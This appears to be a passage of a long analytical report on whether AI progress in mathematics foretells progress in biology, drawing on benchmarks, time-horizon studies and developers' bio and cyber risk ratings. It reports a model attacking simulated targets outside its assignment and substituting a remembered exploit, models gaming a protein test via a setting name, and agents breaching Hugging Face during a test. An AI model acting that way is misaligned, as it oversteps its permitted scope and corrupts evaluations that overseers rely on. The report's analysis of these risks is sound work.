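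Epoch AI offers two explanations for the large first component. In a "deep" world, one underlying ability drives performance in every field, so improving it raises performance in all of them. This resembles Yudkowsky's common core of reasoning. In a "contingent" world, each ability needs separate work, and scores rise together because developers do all of that work at once. Benchmark scores look much the same in both worlds. Epoch AI takes the Claude component as slight evidence for the contingent one, since Anthropic's focus on agentic coding did not make its models exceptional at advanced mathematics.

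In a deep world, AI's success in mathematics would suggest that it will also succeed in biology, but in a contingent world, progress in biology would depend on how much money and data developers put into that field.

The number of factors an analyst finds also depends on which models and tests are in the table. The *ADELE technical blog* notes that in 2023 one team found three factors (reasoning, comprehension and language modelling), while another researcher found only one. An analyst cannot find a separate factor for wet-lab skill in a table with hardly any wet-lab tests.

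### Mathematics within the general index

Epoch AI also combines benchmarks (currently 41) into a single score for each model, the Epoch Capabilities Index. The scale is arbitrary, and Epoch AI sets it so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150. Some fields also have their own index, which uses only the benchmarks in that field.

Epoch AI's *Claude overperforms at software engineering and underperforms at math* (May 2026) reported that Claude models score lower in mathematics, and higher in software, than their general scores predict. The software advantage has lasted through most generations. The mathematics gap may be closing, because the mathematics scores of Opus 4.6 and 4.7 were both within one point of their general scores.

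GPT-6 Astra has the opposite profile. In September, Epoch AI gave it scores of 166 overall, 170 in mathematics and 164 in software. The general index rose 16 points in the 13 months between GPT-5 and GPT-6 Astra, or about 15 points a year. At that rate, the six-point gap between mathematics and software equals about five months of progress, which is short compared with a lag of several years.

Nobody can extend this calculation to biology yet, because Epoch AI's *Domain-specific ECI* describes indexes only for mathematics, software engineering and cybersecurity. Epoch AI also scales these indexes to rise at the same overall pace as its general index, and warns that they cannot show whether one field is improving faster than another. They can show that a model is unusually good at mathematics compared with other models, but not that models in general are further along in mathematics than in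 biology.

### Perfect correlation with a lag

Even a perfect correlation between two fields would not reveal the lag. To see why, suppose a model's score on a test depends only on its general ability *C*, through the same S-shaped curve that Epoch AI uses:

score = 1 / (1 + *e*<sup>−*α*(*C* − *D*)</sup>)

*D* is the test's difficulty, defined as the ability needed to score 50%, and *α* is how steeply scores rise around that point. Suppose a mathematics test has a *D* of 150 and a biology test has a *D* of 165, *α* is 0.1 for both, and ability rises by 15 points a year.

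| Year | General ability | Mathematics score | Biology score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 135 | 18% | 5% |
| 1 | 150 | 50% | 18% |
| 2 | 165 | 82% | 50% |
| 3 | 180 | 95% | 82% |
| 4 | 195 | 99% | 95% |

The tests rank these five models identically, so the rank correlation is 1. Yet biology reaches every score exactly a year after mathematics:

lag = (165 − 150) / 15 = 1 year

If the biology test had a difficulty of 225, the rank correlation would still be 1, but the lag would be five years. Correlation measures whether two scores move in the same direction, while the lag depends on how far apart the difficulties are and how fast ability rises.

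A shared factor does not rule out a plateau either. If general ability stopped at 160, scores would stay at 73% in mathematics and 38% in biology, and biology would never catch up even though both depend on the same factor. In a deep world, a plateau would stop progress in both fields at the same time.

The human baseline also matters, because the best specialists may score well above or below 50%. If specialists score *h*, a model needs an ability of *D* + ln(*h*/(1 − *h*))/*α* to match them. Suppose mathematicians score 90% on the invented mathematics test and biologists score 22% on the biology test, about what specialists scored on the Virology Capabilities Test. AI would pass the biologists at an ability of about 152 and the mathematicians at about 172. It would therefore pass the biologists roughly sixteen months earlier, even though the biology test is harder for AI.

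These are not estimates for the real fields, since nobody has measured the distance between mathematics and wet-lab biology, as 15 points or anything else. The essay *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* also argues that the spacing on Epoch AI's index comes from modelling assumptions, much as the spacing of IQ scores does.

### Task lengths in different fields

METR, a research organisation that tests AI agents, uses a measure that is easier to compare between fields, called the 50% time horizon. It is the length of task, timed by how long skilled people take, at which a model succeeds half the time. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) estimated it from nine existing benchmarks, mostly using published scores.

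| Field | Time horizon in 2025 | Growth |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics contests, science questions and software | About 50 to 200 minutes or more | Doubled every 2 to 6 months |
| Operating a computer through its screen or web pages | 40 to 100 times shorter | Similar |
| Tesla's self-driving software | Not directly comparable | Doubled about every 20 months |

METR found no field in which growth was clearly slower than exponential. Computer use was about two years behind the intellectual fields, even though it was improving at a similar rate. A time horizon 50 times shorter is log<sub>2</sub>(50), or about 5.6, doublings behind, which is 23 months at four months per doubling.

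A fixed delay like this is a real case of the invented example. At the slower growth rate of self-driving, though, closing the same 50-fold gap would have taken more than nine years. The length of a lag in wet-lab work therefore depends as much on its growth rate as on how far behind it is today, and METR measured neither. GPQA, a test of graduate-level questions, was the closest thing to biology in the comparison. METR listed a test on laboratory protocols among possible future experiments.

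The sample probably makes progress look more uniform than it is. METR notes that benchmarks contain disproportionately many tasks that are easy to score, and that people may tend to build benchmarks in fields where they expect progress soon. Some of the human completion times were estimates, and the computer-use results were especially uncertain.

Computer use has improved a great deal since then. People completed about 72% of the tasks in the original version of OSWorld, a benchmark for computer use. *Scientific reasoning does not reliably translate into scientific forecasting in frontier AI* (Wu, Lu and colleagues, 2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.8 scored 83.4% on a revised version in May 2026. The versions differ, so the scores are not strictly comparable, but they suggest that AI can be two years behind in one field and still catch up with people there soon afterwards.

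METR's later updates concern software. In January, METR (2026) found that the software horizon had doubled every 196 days on average since 2019, the same as its earlier estimate. In *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR warns that its current tasks cannot reliably measure horizons above 16 hours. It still cites the 2025 comparison for other fields, and expects horizons across all economically valuable tasks to range over several orders of magnitude.

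Once AI gets close to experts in a field, it has often passed them quickly. In *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier*, Margondai, Rader and colleagues (2026) reviewed cases in which AI overtook an expert baseline and found that it repeatedly went from well below the baseline to at or above it in one to two years. On GPQA, for example, experts scored 65% in late 2023 and the best model scored 39%, but AI passed the experts within roughly a year. However, a review of such cases leaves out the fields where AI remains far behind. They also cite a finding that robots succeed at only 12% of real household tasks, which is a more relevant warning for wet-lab work than any set of science questions.

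### Training on mathematics alone

A more direct way to distinguish the deep and contingent worlds is to improve a model at mathematics and see what else gets better. Huan, Li and colleagues (2025) first tested more than 20 publicly available reasoning models in *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?* Most of the models that did well at mathematics failed to transfer their gains to other fields. Models trained with reinforcement learning transferred more than models trained to imitate written solutions.

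Developers train their models in different ways, so Huan and colleagues then ran a controlled experiment. They trained copies of Qwen3-14B-Base, a fairly small language model, on the same mathematics problems. They trained some copies to imitate solutions written by a larger model, and another by reinforcement learning, with a reward for each correct final answer.

| Test | Before training | After imitation | After reinforcement learning |
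|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024, contest mathematics | 13.0% | 52.0% | 55.7% |
| GPQA, graduate-level science | 42.6% | 55.9% | 57.7% |
| HeadQA, healthcare exam questions | 37.6% | 34.8% | 40.2% |
| ACPBench, planning | 10.7% | 68.6% | 65.4% |
| LiveCodeBench, programming | 29.7% | 21.9% | 40.6% |

The copy that learned by imitating detailed reasoning (the imitation column) improved almost as much at mathematics as the reinforcement-learning copy, but became worse at programming and healthcare questions. Reinforcement learning improved all five scores. Success in mathematics therefore predicts success elsewhere only if we know how the developer achieved it. Huan and colleagues also found that reinforcement learning changed the model's internal workings less than imitation did, which may explain why it preserved other skills.

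A transferability index summarises the effect by dividing the average relative gain on other reasoning tests by the average relative gain in mathematics. The reinforcement-learning copy scored 79.6%, but most of that figure comes from the planning test, where the score rose sixfold from a very low start. Without that test, the published scores give an index of about 15%. The starting model had not yet learned to follow instructions well, so part of the planning gain may come from learning how to answer the questions at all.

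The results most relevant to biology are modest. The healthcare score rose by only 2.6 percentage points. The GPQA score rose by 15, but GPQA mixes biology with physics and chemistry, and scores on the physics questions may have risen more. These results are still evidence of transfer, and against Ruthenis's view that skill from verifiable rewards stays in its own field. But the tests used exam questions and a model much weaker than today's best, and they did not include choosing the next experiment, the task where LabBench found AI weakest.

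### Where AI systems improve themselves

If skill transferred freely, AI systems should be able to improve themselves wherever they are already competent. Tan, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *System for Recursive Self-Improving Systems Themselves*, looked at where researchers have built self-improvement loops. In such a loop, a system studies its results, changes its own training data, weights or supporting software, and runs the next round with those changes. The robotic laboratory that GPT-5 directed would not count, because GPT-5 changed the recipes rather than itself.

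Tan and colleagues counted 55 loops in 22 domains and placed each domain on a ladder according to how people check its practical work.

| Rung | Method of checking | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A program runs a test or matches an exact answer | Software, science questions with set answers |
| 2 | A simulation | Circuit and structural design |
| 3 | Reproducing a published result | Computational biology |
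| 4 | Carrying out a protocol with an instrument | Wet-lab chemistry, making new materials |
| 5 | Expert judgement with no known answer | Law, policy, history |

Domains on higher rungs had fewer loops, with a rank correlation of −0.75. All but two of the 55 loops were on the first three rungs. The one loop on the fourth rung was in robotic manipulation, not wet-lab work. Single-cell genomics, where much of the work is data analysis, had a loop even though models scored lower there (52.8) than on wet-lab protocols (59.2).

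Domains where models were more capable also had more loops, with a correlation of 0.64. To separate the two explanations, Tan and colleagues calculated partial correlations, which estimate how two things vary together when a third is held constant. They could do this for only 17 domains because the others lacked a comparable capability score. The correlation between rung and loops was −0.67 with capability held constant. The correlation between capability and loops fell to 0.45 with rung held constant, and was not statistically significant.

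Capability could matter just as much as verification in setting the frontier of self-improvement, although Tan and colleagues conclude that verification, not capability, sets it. With 17 domains, a rough 95% interval for the strength of the effect runs from 0.26 to 0.87 for verification and from −0.06 to 0.77 for capability, and these overlap too much to show that verification matters more.

Tan and colleagues also chose cases in a way that favours their conclusion. They counted only systems with a reported numerical result on a named benchmark, which excludes work that is hard to score. When the count more than doubled in August 2026, they added four domains to cover the new systems' tests, and all four were on the first two rungs. Those four domains affect the −0.75 but not the partial correlations. Tan and colleagues also assigned the rungs themselves, and they are promoting their own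 self-improving system.

Loops measure where researchers have automated improvement, not how good AI is. The count still fits the checking argument, and it predicts a shorter lag for computational biology than for wet-lab biology. Automated laboratories could change this, and Tan and colleagues expect the first self-improvement loops in the physical world to appear there.

### Predicting advances in AI and biology

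Choosing good experiments requires some sense of what is likely to work. Wu and colleagues tested AI models for this sense with CUSP, a set of 17,429 questions about 4,760 scientific advances from January 2024 to March 2026. Depending on the question, a model had to predict whether an advance would happen, choose the method that would achieve it, propose a method itself, or predict the month the advance would become public. The six models included GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, but also older ones such as GPT-4o.

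A date forecast that is off by *d* months scores *e*<sup>−0.1*d*</sup>, so an exact answer scores 1. The models averaged 0.481 on advances in AI and 0.272 on advances in biology, which are the scores they would get if every forecast were off by about seven months in AI and 13 months in biology. The models tended to predict that advances would come later than they did.

Wu and colleagues used different sources for the two fields, so the difference may be due as much to the kinds of questions asked as to the fields themselves. The biology advances came from papers in *Nature*, *Science* and *Cell*. The AI advances came from lists of popular papers and from benchmark leaderboards, where scores rise fairly regularly. Predicting when a leaderboard score will reach 83% is a different kind of task from predicting when someone will find a drug with a particular effect in mice.

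The date score also has little to do with scientific ability. Llama 3.3, the weakest model at identifying methods, had the best date score, 0.500, while GPT-5.4, the strongest at identifying methods, scored 0.270 on dates. Always guessing the average date of the advances beat every model. This approach scored 0.857 on the period used for GPT-5.4, which ran only from the model's knowledge cutoff in August 2025 to March 2026, so a guess near the middle could never be far wrong. It has an unfair advantage because a real forecaster wouldn't know the average date, but its success shows how strongly the score depends on the range of dates.

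CUSP has no separate category for mathematics, the field where AI is furthest ahead, so it compares biology with AI research instead. The fields also rank differently on its other questions. When models had to pick the method behind an advance from several options, they were right 63.5% of the time in biology and 53.4% in AI. When models proposed their own methods, biology had the highest average score of any field, although it was only 4.05 out of 10.

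## The order in which dangerous capabilities have appeared

AI developers declared a dangerous level of ability in biology before cybersecurity, but cybersecurity was the first field to reach OpenAI's highest level. OpenAI began treating a model as High capability in biology and chemistry in July 2025, and in cybersecurity in February 2026. In September 2026 it rated GPT-6 Astra Critical in cybersecurity but only High in biology. Biology's lag behind mathematics looks short judging by the High ratings and long judging by the Critical rating, but both impressions depend on how hard each level is to reach.

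### What the levels mean

OpenAI sets its capability thresholds in its Preparedness Framework. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), a model reaches the High threshold in biology and chemistry if it can give novices meaningful help in creating known severe threats. It reaches the Critical threshold if it can help an expert develop a highly dangerous new kind of threat, or can complete the whole engineering process without human involvement.

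In cybersecurity, a High model removes bottlenecks that limit attacks at scale, for example by automating attacks on reasonably well-defended targets. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), a model qualifies as Critical if it can find and exploit previously unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected real systems without human help. It also qualifies if it can devise and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-protected target, given only the goal.

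Anthropic defines two levels of AI capability for chemical and biological weapons. A CB-1 model can significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, to obtain and use known weapons that could cause catastrophic damage. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1 describes a CB-2 model as one that can stand in for the world-leading specialists whose scarcity is now the main barrier to new weapons, so that a well-funded team would no longer need to recruit one.

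None of these levels requires AI to surpass the best biologists. CB-2 comes closest, but an AI can reach it by matching what one leading specialist would contribute. High and CB-1 require much less, because they concern known threats and people with little training.

### Eighteen months of declarations

| Date | Model | Biology and chemistry | Cybersecurity |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2025 | Claude Opus 4 (Anthropic) | Stricter safeguards, as a precaution | No level declared |
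| July 2025 | ChatGPT agent (OpenAI) | High, as a precaution | Below High |
| February 2026 | GPT-5.3-Codex (OpenAI) | High | High |
| June 2026 | Claude Mythos 5 (Anthropic) | CB-1, not CB-2 | No level declared |
| August 2026 | GPT-5.6 Sol, updated (OpenAI) | High | High |
| September 2026 | Claude Mythos 5.1 (Anthropic) | CB-1, not CB-2 | No level declared |
| September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra (OpenAI) | High | Critical |
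| October 2026 | GPT-Rosalind-6 (OpenAI) | High | Critical |

Biology reached High seven months before cybersecurity did. Cybersecurity reached Critical seven months after that. Biology was still at High in October 2026, fifteen months after its first rating.

The last row covers GPT-Rosalind-6, a version of GPT-6 Astra for life scientists with the same weights, no extra training and fewer refusals, according to Infobae's *OpenAI lanzó una IA para biología que responde más consultas de riesgo* (2026). OpenAI built it for biology but rates it more dangerous in cybersecurity. An earlier version did have extra training in biology, and OpenAI found that it was also below Critical.

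Critical ability in cybersecurity also became cheaper quickly. Help Net Security's *GPT-6.1 Terra meets OpenAI's Critical cyber threshold* (2026) reports that a second model reached the Critical threshold eight weeks after Astra, at a tenth of Astra's price per token (the fragments of text a model reads and writes).

However, the reversal appears only in OpenAI's ratings. Anthropic reports its cyber tests separately from its chemical and biological levels and has announced no comparable cyber level. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI began rewriting its framework in August, so its future ratings may not be comparable with the current ones.

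### Where each bar sits

The Critical threshold is probably harder to reach in biology than in cybersecurity. Both definitions mention acting without human help, but a software attack happens entirely on computers, while the full engineering process in biology includes wet-lab work. A model equally skilled in both fields could therefore meet the threshold in cybersecurity but not in biology, because it could not do the lab work itself.

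A previously unknown software flaw is usually a new example of a familiar kind of mistake, in code that a model can read and run. Designing a new biological threat, by contrast, would require predicting how living things behave, which biologists often cannot do without an experiment.

A higher bar does not explain everything, because Astra also fell short on tests that need no physical work. OpenAI uses four prediction tasks as signs of Critical ability in biology. Three of them are scored so that higher is better:

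| What the model predicts | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra | Critical mark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assembly of virus shells used in gene therapy | 0.529 | 0.528 | 0.600 |
| Effects of changes to a human protein | 0.30 | 0.40 | 0.60 |
| Interactions between viruses and host cells | 0.43 | 0.45 | 0.75 |

Astra also scored below the threshold on the fourth task, which concerns the evolution of viruses that infect bacteria. OpenAI set the thresholds with advice from outside experts and calls them preliminary, so they are judgements about where danger begins. The lack of progress between models is easier to interpret than the missed thresholds. The first score did not improve from GPT-5.6 Sol to Astra. If each new model improved by as much as Astra did over GPT-5.6 Sol, the protein score would reach its threshold after two more models and the virus–host score after fifteen.

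Even these tests can mislead. In an older one, the model had to find which of five proteins would bind to a target, without being told that only one would. Picking one at random would succeed 20% of the time, yet GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.6% and Astra scored zero. OpenAI then noticed that some unfinished versions of its models had worked out from the name of a software setting that only one protein would bind, and it has now retired the test.

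Anthropic has reworded CB-2, its upper threshold, and may have moved it. ConductAtlas' *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification* records that the earlier definition focused on help for "moderately resourced expert-backed teams", while the new one depends on whether a model can replace a world-leading specialist. Anthropic calls this a clarification. In June, Anthropic said that Mythos 5 without safeguards could significantly help well-resourced attackers but did not cross CB-2. It called the decision on CB-2 "a much less clear judgment than for previous models". Mythos 5 might well have crossed the threshold under the original wording.

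### Precaution and severity

In July 2025, OpenAI gave its first High rating in biology to ChatGPT agent, a model that could operate a web browser and run programs. The rating was a precaution, and OpenAI acknowledged that it had no definitive evidence that the model could meaningfully help a novice. It had warned a month earlier that such a rating was coming, as Fortune (2025) reported. Anthropic had made a similar choice that May, when it applied stricter safeguards to Claude Opus 4 because it could not rule out that the model gave dangerous help, according to a summary of Anthropic's 2025 *System card*.

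The biology rating is still partly precautionary. Astra scored above OpenAI's thresholds on three of the four tests for High, but OpenAI thinks two of those three may be saturated. On the fourth, which covers fixing errors in published laboratory procedures, Astra scored 41%, below the threshold of 54%. That threshold is the 80th-percentile score among 19 scientists with doctorates. OpenAI adds that further wet-lab trials could change its conclusion.

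One of the three passes also depends on how OpenAI counts refusals. The pass mark on a 60-question test of tacit knowledge is 80%, or 48 correct answers. Astra answered 38 correctly, but OpenAI credits it with 54 by counting every refusal as correct, in case the model was withholding what it knew. GPT-Rosalind-6 is a partial check because it has the same weights and refuses less. By Infobae's figures, it answered 78.3% correctly, or 47 questions, one short of the pass mark. It still refused some questions, so its true score may be higher.

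The early rating was based on evidence as well as precaution. The best models had already outscored specialists on written virology questions, and in 2025 the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced AI, reported that models had become better than scientists with doctorates at troubleshooting experiments. These results were about the models' advice, and nobody had shown that the advice would enable a novice to succeed.

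By contrast, OpenAI had seen a model do what its Critical cyber level describes. In tests, Astra found unknown flaws in a well-protected browser and combined them into an attack that took over the computer when the browser opened a file. It also gained full control of a well-protected operating system from an ordinary user's account. OpenAI therefore based its cyber rating on completed attacks and its biology rating on what a model might enable.

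There is a good reason to require less evidence in biology. Suppose safeguards cost *C*, a successful attack would cause a loss of *L*, and the safeguards would prevent it. A developer should add them when the probability of an attack is above

*p* = *C* / *L*

In an invented example where *C* is 1 and the loss is 1,000 from a biological attack and 50 from a cyberattack, the developer should act at a probability of 0.1% in biology and 2% in cybersecurity. A developer that reasoned this way would warn about biology first even if its model were better at hacking. OpenAI cites severity when it explains why it tests biological risks more than chemical ones.

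### What changed between two models

GPT-6 Astra came out in early September, about two months after GPT-5.6 Sol. The two models took many of the same tests, so comparing their results gives better evidence of ability than comparing the dates of ratings.

The improvement in cybersecurity was large. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn 41 known browser flaws into working attacks. Astra's recall of training data inflated that score. In one case, it could not exploit the assigned flaw, so it used a different one it remembered from 2024. OpenAI therefore built a second test from 20 flaws made public after Astra's training data ended. On this test, Astra took control of the target far more often than GPT-5.6 Sol, and found and used two unreported flaws.

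The UK AI Security Institute also found that, with OpenAI's cyber filters switched off, Astra carried out an attack on simulated targets outside its assignment in 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol (The Next Web, *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests*, 2026). Astra may have been more able to complete such attacks, more inclined to try them, or both.

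Mathematical ability also improved sharply. The institute tested models on competition problems without letting them write out their reasoning. GPT-5.6 Sol could solve half of the problems that take humans 3.6 minutes, while Astra could solve half of those that take 30.9 minutes, an increase of about three doublings. The institute warns that Astra may have seen some of the problems in training.

Astra improved little on its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, in biology. SecureBio found that Astra set a record of 57.8% on the Virology Capabilities Test, a few points above Sol, and scored about the same as Sol on knowledge of human pathogens. On World-Class Biology it scored 59.2%, below Sol's 67.6%, after OpenAI corrected an earlier figure that came from a test with web search. These scores exclude questions that Astra refused, which it might have answered well. Its clearest gain was on a task that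 is mostly programming, rebuilding biological AI systems from published papers. Astra's versions reached 83% of the published performance, compared with 69% for Sol's.

The improvement from one model to the next was large in mathematics and cybersecurity and small in most of biology, which makes it hard to attribute the reversal in OpenAI's ratings to definitions alone. But this is one comparison between two models from one company, and scores on some of the biology tests may already be too close to the maximum to show much improvement.

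### Does quick feedback explain the order?

An attack on software resembles a formal proof because a computer can usually check within minutes whether the attack worked. ExploitBench's grader checks for 16 signs of progress, from reaching the faulty code to being able to run any program on the target. A developer could reward a model for such signs during training, much as researchers reward each sound step of a proof in Lean.

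Biology has few checks of this kind. For three of its four Critical tests, OpenAI had to obtain unpublished measurements from laboratories. It retired a test of DNA design because another AI model had supplied the answers used for scoring, so a high score might have meant only that Astra had learned to copy that model's mistakes.

Software checks are faster but imperfect. OpenAI found that the public grader for another benchmark, with 183 browser flaws, could not reliably determine whether a model had found the intended flaw, so OpenAI had to assign a second AI agent to investigate each answer. In mathematics, Lean can reliably check whether a proof is valid.

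Quick feedback is a good explanation for why cybersecurity overtook biology in 2026, but it cannot explain why biology reached High first. Reaching that level mostly takes knowledge and troubleshooting, which models can learn from text, and the rating probably came earlier as a precaution. Hacking ability may also have risen quickly because developers have invested heavily in programming, and a model that understands code well will find more of its flaws. Separating these causes would require knowing how much of Astra's training involved attacking software rather than writing it.

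In *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (2026), a preprint from the UK AI Security Institute and the University of Oxford, Hackenburg and colleagues found that AI out-persuaded debate champions and was nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real donations. This is stronger evidence of superhuman performance than most biology tests provide, because the AI was compared with professionals on a real-world outcome.

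Developers' own tests of persuasion are less conclusive. A version of Mythos 5.1 without safeguards scored within the range that Anthropic associates with its second tier of harmful manipulation, but Anthropic called the result inconclusive because the test seemed saturated and its targets were simulated people.

People take minutes to respond to an argument. A computer can check an exploit faster than that, while most cells take much longer to respond to a drug. The order in which AI surpassed specialists therefore roughly follows the speed of feedback. But models may have learned to persuade from the enormous amount of persuasive writing in their training data, and three or four fields are too few to establish a rule.

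### Danger without superhuman biology

If an attacker uses a known method, AI does not have to discover anything. It only has to give the advice that a competent specialist would give. To see how much extra danger superhuman advice would add, suppose an attack succeeds only if the attackers have a sound plan, materials, laboratory skill and a working organisation, and that these are independent:

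*P* = *p*<sub>plan</sub> × *p*<sub>materials</sub> × *p*<sub>skill</sub> × *p*<sub>organisation</sub>

Let the last three probabilities be 10%, 10% and 20%, all invented.

| Source of the plan | Chance that the plan is sound | Chance that the attack succeeds |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 20% | 0.04% |
| AI as good as a specialist | 90% | 0.18% |
| Flawless AI | 100% | 0.20% |

Specialist-level advice makes success 4.5 times as likely, and flawless advice makes it 5 times as likely. For known methods, most of the danger from better planning would therefore arrive before AI surpassed the best biologists. Superhuman ability would matter much more for new threats, for which no specialist has a sound plan.

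In cybersecurity too, models that OpenAI had not rated Critical, its top level, have already caused real harm. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's systems during a test. Astra was not involved, and OpenAI had not rated any earlier model Critical.

There are signs that AI help in biology is approaching specialist level. In August, Anthropic said that Claude Fable 5 could "outperform experts on some highly complex biological tasks", according to the Hindustan Times. Anthropic also asked experts to rate, from 0 to 4, how much Mythos 5.1 helped with catastrophic scenarios. The biologists' median rating was 2, meaning the model saves an expert meaningful time and fills gaps in neighbouring fields. A 3 would have meant help comparable to a knowledgeable specialist's. No expert has yet given any Anthropic model a 4, the score for insights that only a world leader could offer.

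A more benign exercise gave a higher estimate. Five biologists with doctorates, each paired with people skilled at using language models, had 16 hours to plan a defence against an imaginary engineered crop disease. Two teams included specialists in plant disease. These teams scored slightly higher on average, but the graders could not reliably tell which plans came from specialists, and the best generalist team beat one specialist team on every measure. Seven of the nine participants who gave an opinion said the task would have been impossible without the model. But every team had the model, so the scores do not measure how much it helped, and nobody tested the plans in a laboratory or a field.

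Mythos 5.1 was weakest at the things that distinguish the best biologists. Anthropic rated it below CB-2 because it had few new ideas, showed poor strategic judgement, was overconfident in its own figures and made mistakes that only an expert would notice. This resembles the LabBench results, in which agents were much better at understanding old experiments than at choosing new ones. A model with all these weaknesses can still help someone follow a known method.

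### What still limits attackers

In 2025 OpenAI acknowledged that access to laboratories and sensitive materials remained a barrier, though not an absolute one. Governments can strengthen that barrier regardless of what AI can do. The United States recently introduced rules on ordering synthetic DNA, according to Homeland Security Newswire's *Our Picks*. AI companies have asked Congress to require sellers to screen orders.

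The user's skill also matters. The one large wet-lab trial found that 2025 models gave beginners little measurable benefit, although better advice from newer models might change that. Anthropic's own tests suggest that users still need expertise to get good help. The company asked scientifically trained fellows there to plan an attack on paper with Mythos 5.1, and reviewers judged the plans only marginally feasible because of large gaps in the practical details. The fellows said they had to draw on their own knowledge to ask useful questions. Anthropic also found that people who could challenge the model caught its errors, while others carried them forward. The novices whom High and CB-1 describe are the least able to challenge the model.

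Organisation is the least studied of the barriers. The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo had money, laboratories and trained scientists in the early 1990s, but its attempts at biological attacks failed, so expertise and funding together are not always enough. One case is too little evidence to estimate how often such groups would fail today, and an AI adviser might have pointed out some of the cult's mistakes.

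The most worrying users may be those who already have some of what an attack requires. In September 2026 Anthropic said it had blocked research that could have led to biological weapons, according to ABC News' *Anthropic says it blocked misuse of AI* (2026). CBS News' *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI* reported that the users were scientists.

Experts disagreed about how dangerous the five cases were. In *Anthropic Park 2*, Wain-Hobson, a critic of risky virus research, points out that the users had tried to hide their identities and get around the safeguards. He quotes the virologist Marc Eloit, who saw no example that required AI but thought AI put such work within reach of more people. Another scientist called one of the projects basic research. Gregory Koblentz, who studies biological weapons policy, said nobody could tell from the published details whether a state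 weapons programme was involved.

These cases do not show that an attack was close, but they do not fit the scenario behind High and CB-1, in which AI enables an untrained person to make a weapon. A working scientist may already have a laboratory, materials and practical skills, so three of the four barriers in the calculation would be lower. An assistant that saves such a person time could therefore be dangerous even if it were much less capable than the best biologists.

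## What could halt progress between the two, and how likely that is

If AI progress stalled now, the world could spend years with AI that helps capable attackers but does little to stop a pandemic. *AI will make biological extinction risks worse before it makes them better* warns of such a period if AI improves slowly, and a stall would lengthen it. A stall would also give alignment researchers more time with AI that proves theorems. The cause of the stall matters because some causes would hold back every field, while others would mainly affect biology.

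| Cause | Mathematics | Biology | What might end it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Too few chips, or too little electricity or money | Slows | Slows | Cheaper chips, better methods |
| Diminishing returns to present methods | Could continue | Probably slows first | A new method |
| A voluntary pause in training | Stops improving | Stops improving | The company's decision |
| A law or treaty that limits training | Stops or slows | Stops or slows | Governments' decision |
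| Limits on biological data or answers | Continues | Held back | Developers' or governments' decision |

### Chips, electricity and money

Tim Genewein, a researcher at Google DeepMind, estimates that the effective computing power available for AI has grown at least tenfold a year for a decade. "Effective" means that he counts better algorithms as if they were extra chips. According to *Что будет после AGI* (2026), a dollar buys about 1.5 times as much computing each year, training algorithms become 3 to 6 times as efficient, and growing investment supplies the rest. If investment stopped growing but the other two trends continued, effective computing power would still grow each year by a factor of

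1.5 × 3 = 4.5 to 1.5 × 6 = 9

Flat spending would therefore slow AI progress without stopping it. The slowdown could be worse than this calculation suggests, because researchers find better algorithms partly by running large experiments, which need more chips.

Spending cannot keep growing at its recent rate for long. Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta planned about $725 billion of capital spending for 2026, 77% more than the year before, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, Meta, and Amazon capex spending to hit $725 billion in 2026*. Five more years of such growth would raise that to $12.6 trillion a year, roughly a tenth of current world output. A shortage of money is therefore more likely towards the end of a five-year lag than in the next six months. Investors could still lose confidence sooner. In November 2026 the stock market fell so far that President Trump intervened,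 according to thezvi's blog post *AI #196*.

*What will AI look like in 2030?* (Owen, 2025), a report for Epoch AI, considers limits on data, electricity, investment and algorithmic efficiency, and concludes that developers can probably overcome each of them if current trends continue. But they would have to overcome all four. If they had an independent 90% chance of overcoming each limit, their chance of overcoming all four would be 0.9<sup>4</sup>, or about 66%.

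A shortage of computing power would affect every field, because developers train general models. But developers might give mathematics and programming a larger share of the chips they had, since training in those fields gives quick results.

### Diminishing returns

Progress could also stall even if money and chips stay plentiful. Genewein says that enlarging models brings diminishing returns and that good training data is scarce. He also thinks current models are weak at learning continuously and at forming fundamentally new concepts. Researchers disagree about whether developers can fix these weaknesses by improving current designs.

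Diminishing returns seem the cause most likely to halt AI progress in biology but not in mathematics. When written data runs out, a model can still practise by writing proofs and checking them with Lean. AlphaZero, a Google DeepMind program that Genewein cites, became superhuman at board games in a similar way, by learning from its own play. But practising wet-lab biology requires a laboratory.

The best evidence on whether returns are diminishing comes from METR, which spent 11 weeks studying Anthropic's data and interviewing its staff. It reported in November 2026 that Anthropic's models had improved about 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, gaining about 29 points a year on an internal index of test scores, up from about 15. 凤凰网's *前OpenAI研究员改口* (2026) gives this ratio a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8, which widens to between 1.1 and 2.9 under other assumptions about how hard the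 tests are. Even a ratio of 1.1 would mean that progress had not slowed.

According to thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, METR also saw no bottleneck or strong diminishing returns that would prevent further acceleration. But Anthropic removed the analysis of bottlenecks from the public report, so outsiders cannot check it. Most tests in the index also have clear goals and checkable answers, which makes the result better evidence about mathematics and software than about choosing experiments.

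METR guessed that AI itself caused about 80% of the extra speed by October 2026. In *Iron Makes Iron*, Dean Ball, who works at OpenAI, reports that some sceptics instead credit Anthropic's spending on computing, which they say is growing even faster than its models' abilities. METR concluded that changes in the growth of training compute could not explain the acceleration, but the public version also omits the evidence for this. If the sceptics are right, each step forward is becoming more expensive, and a shortage of money would slow progress more.

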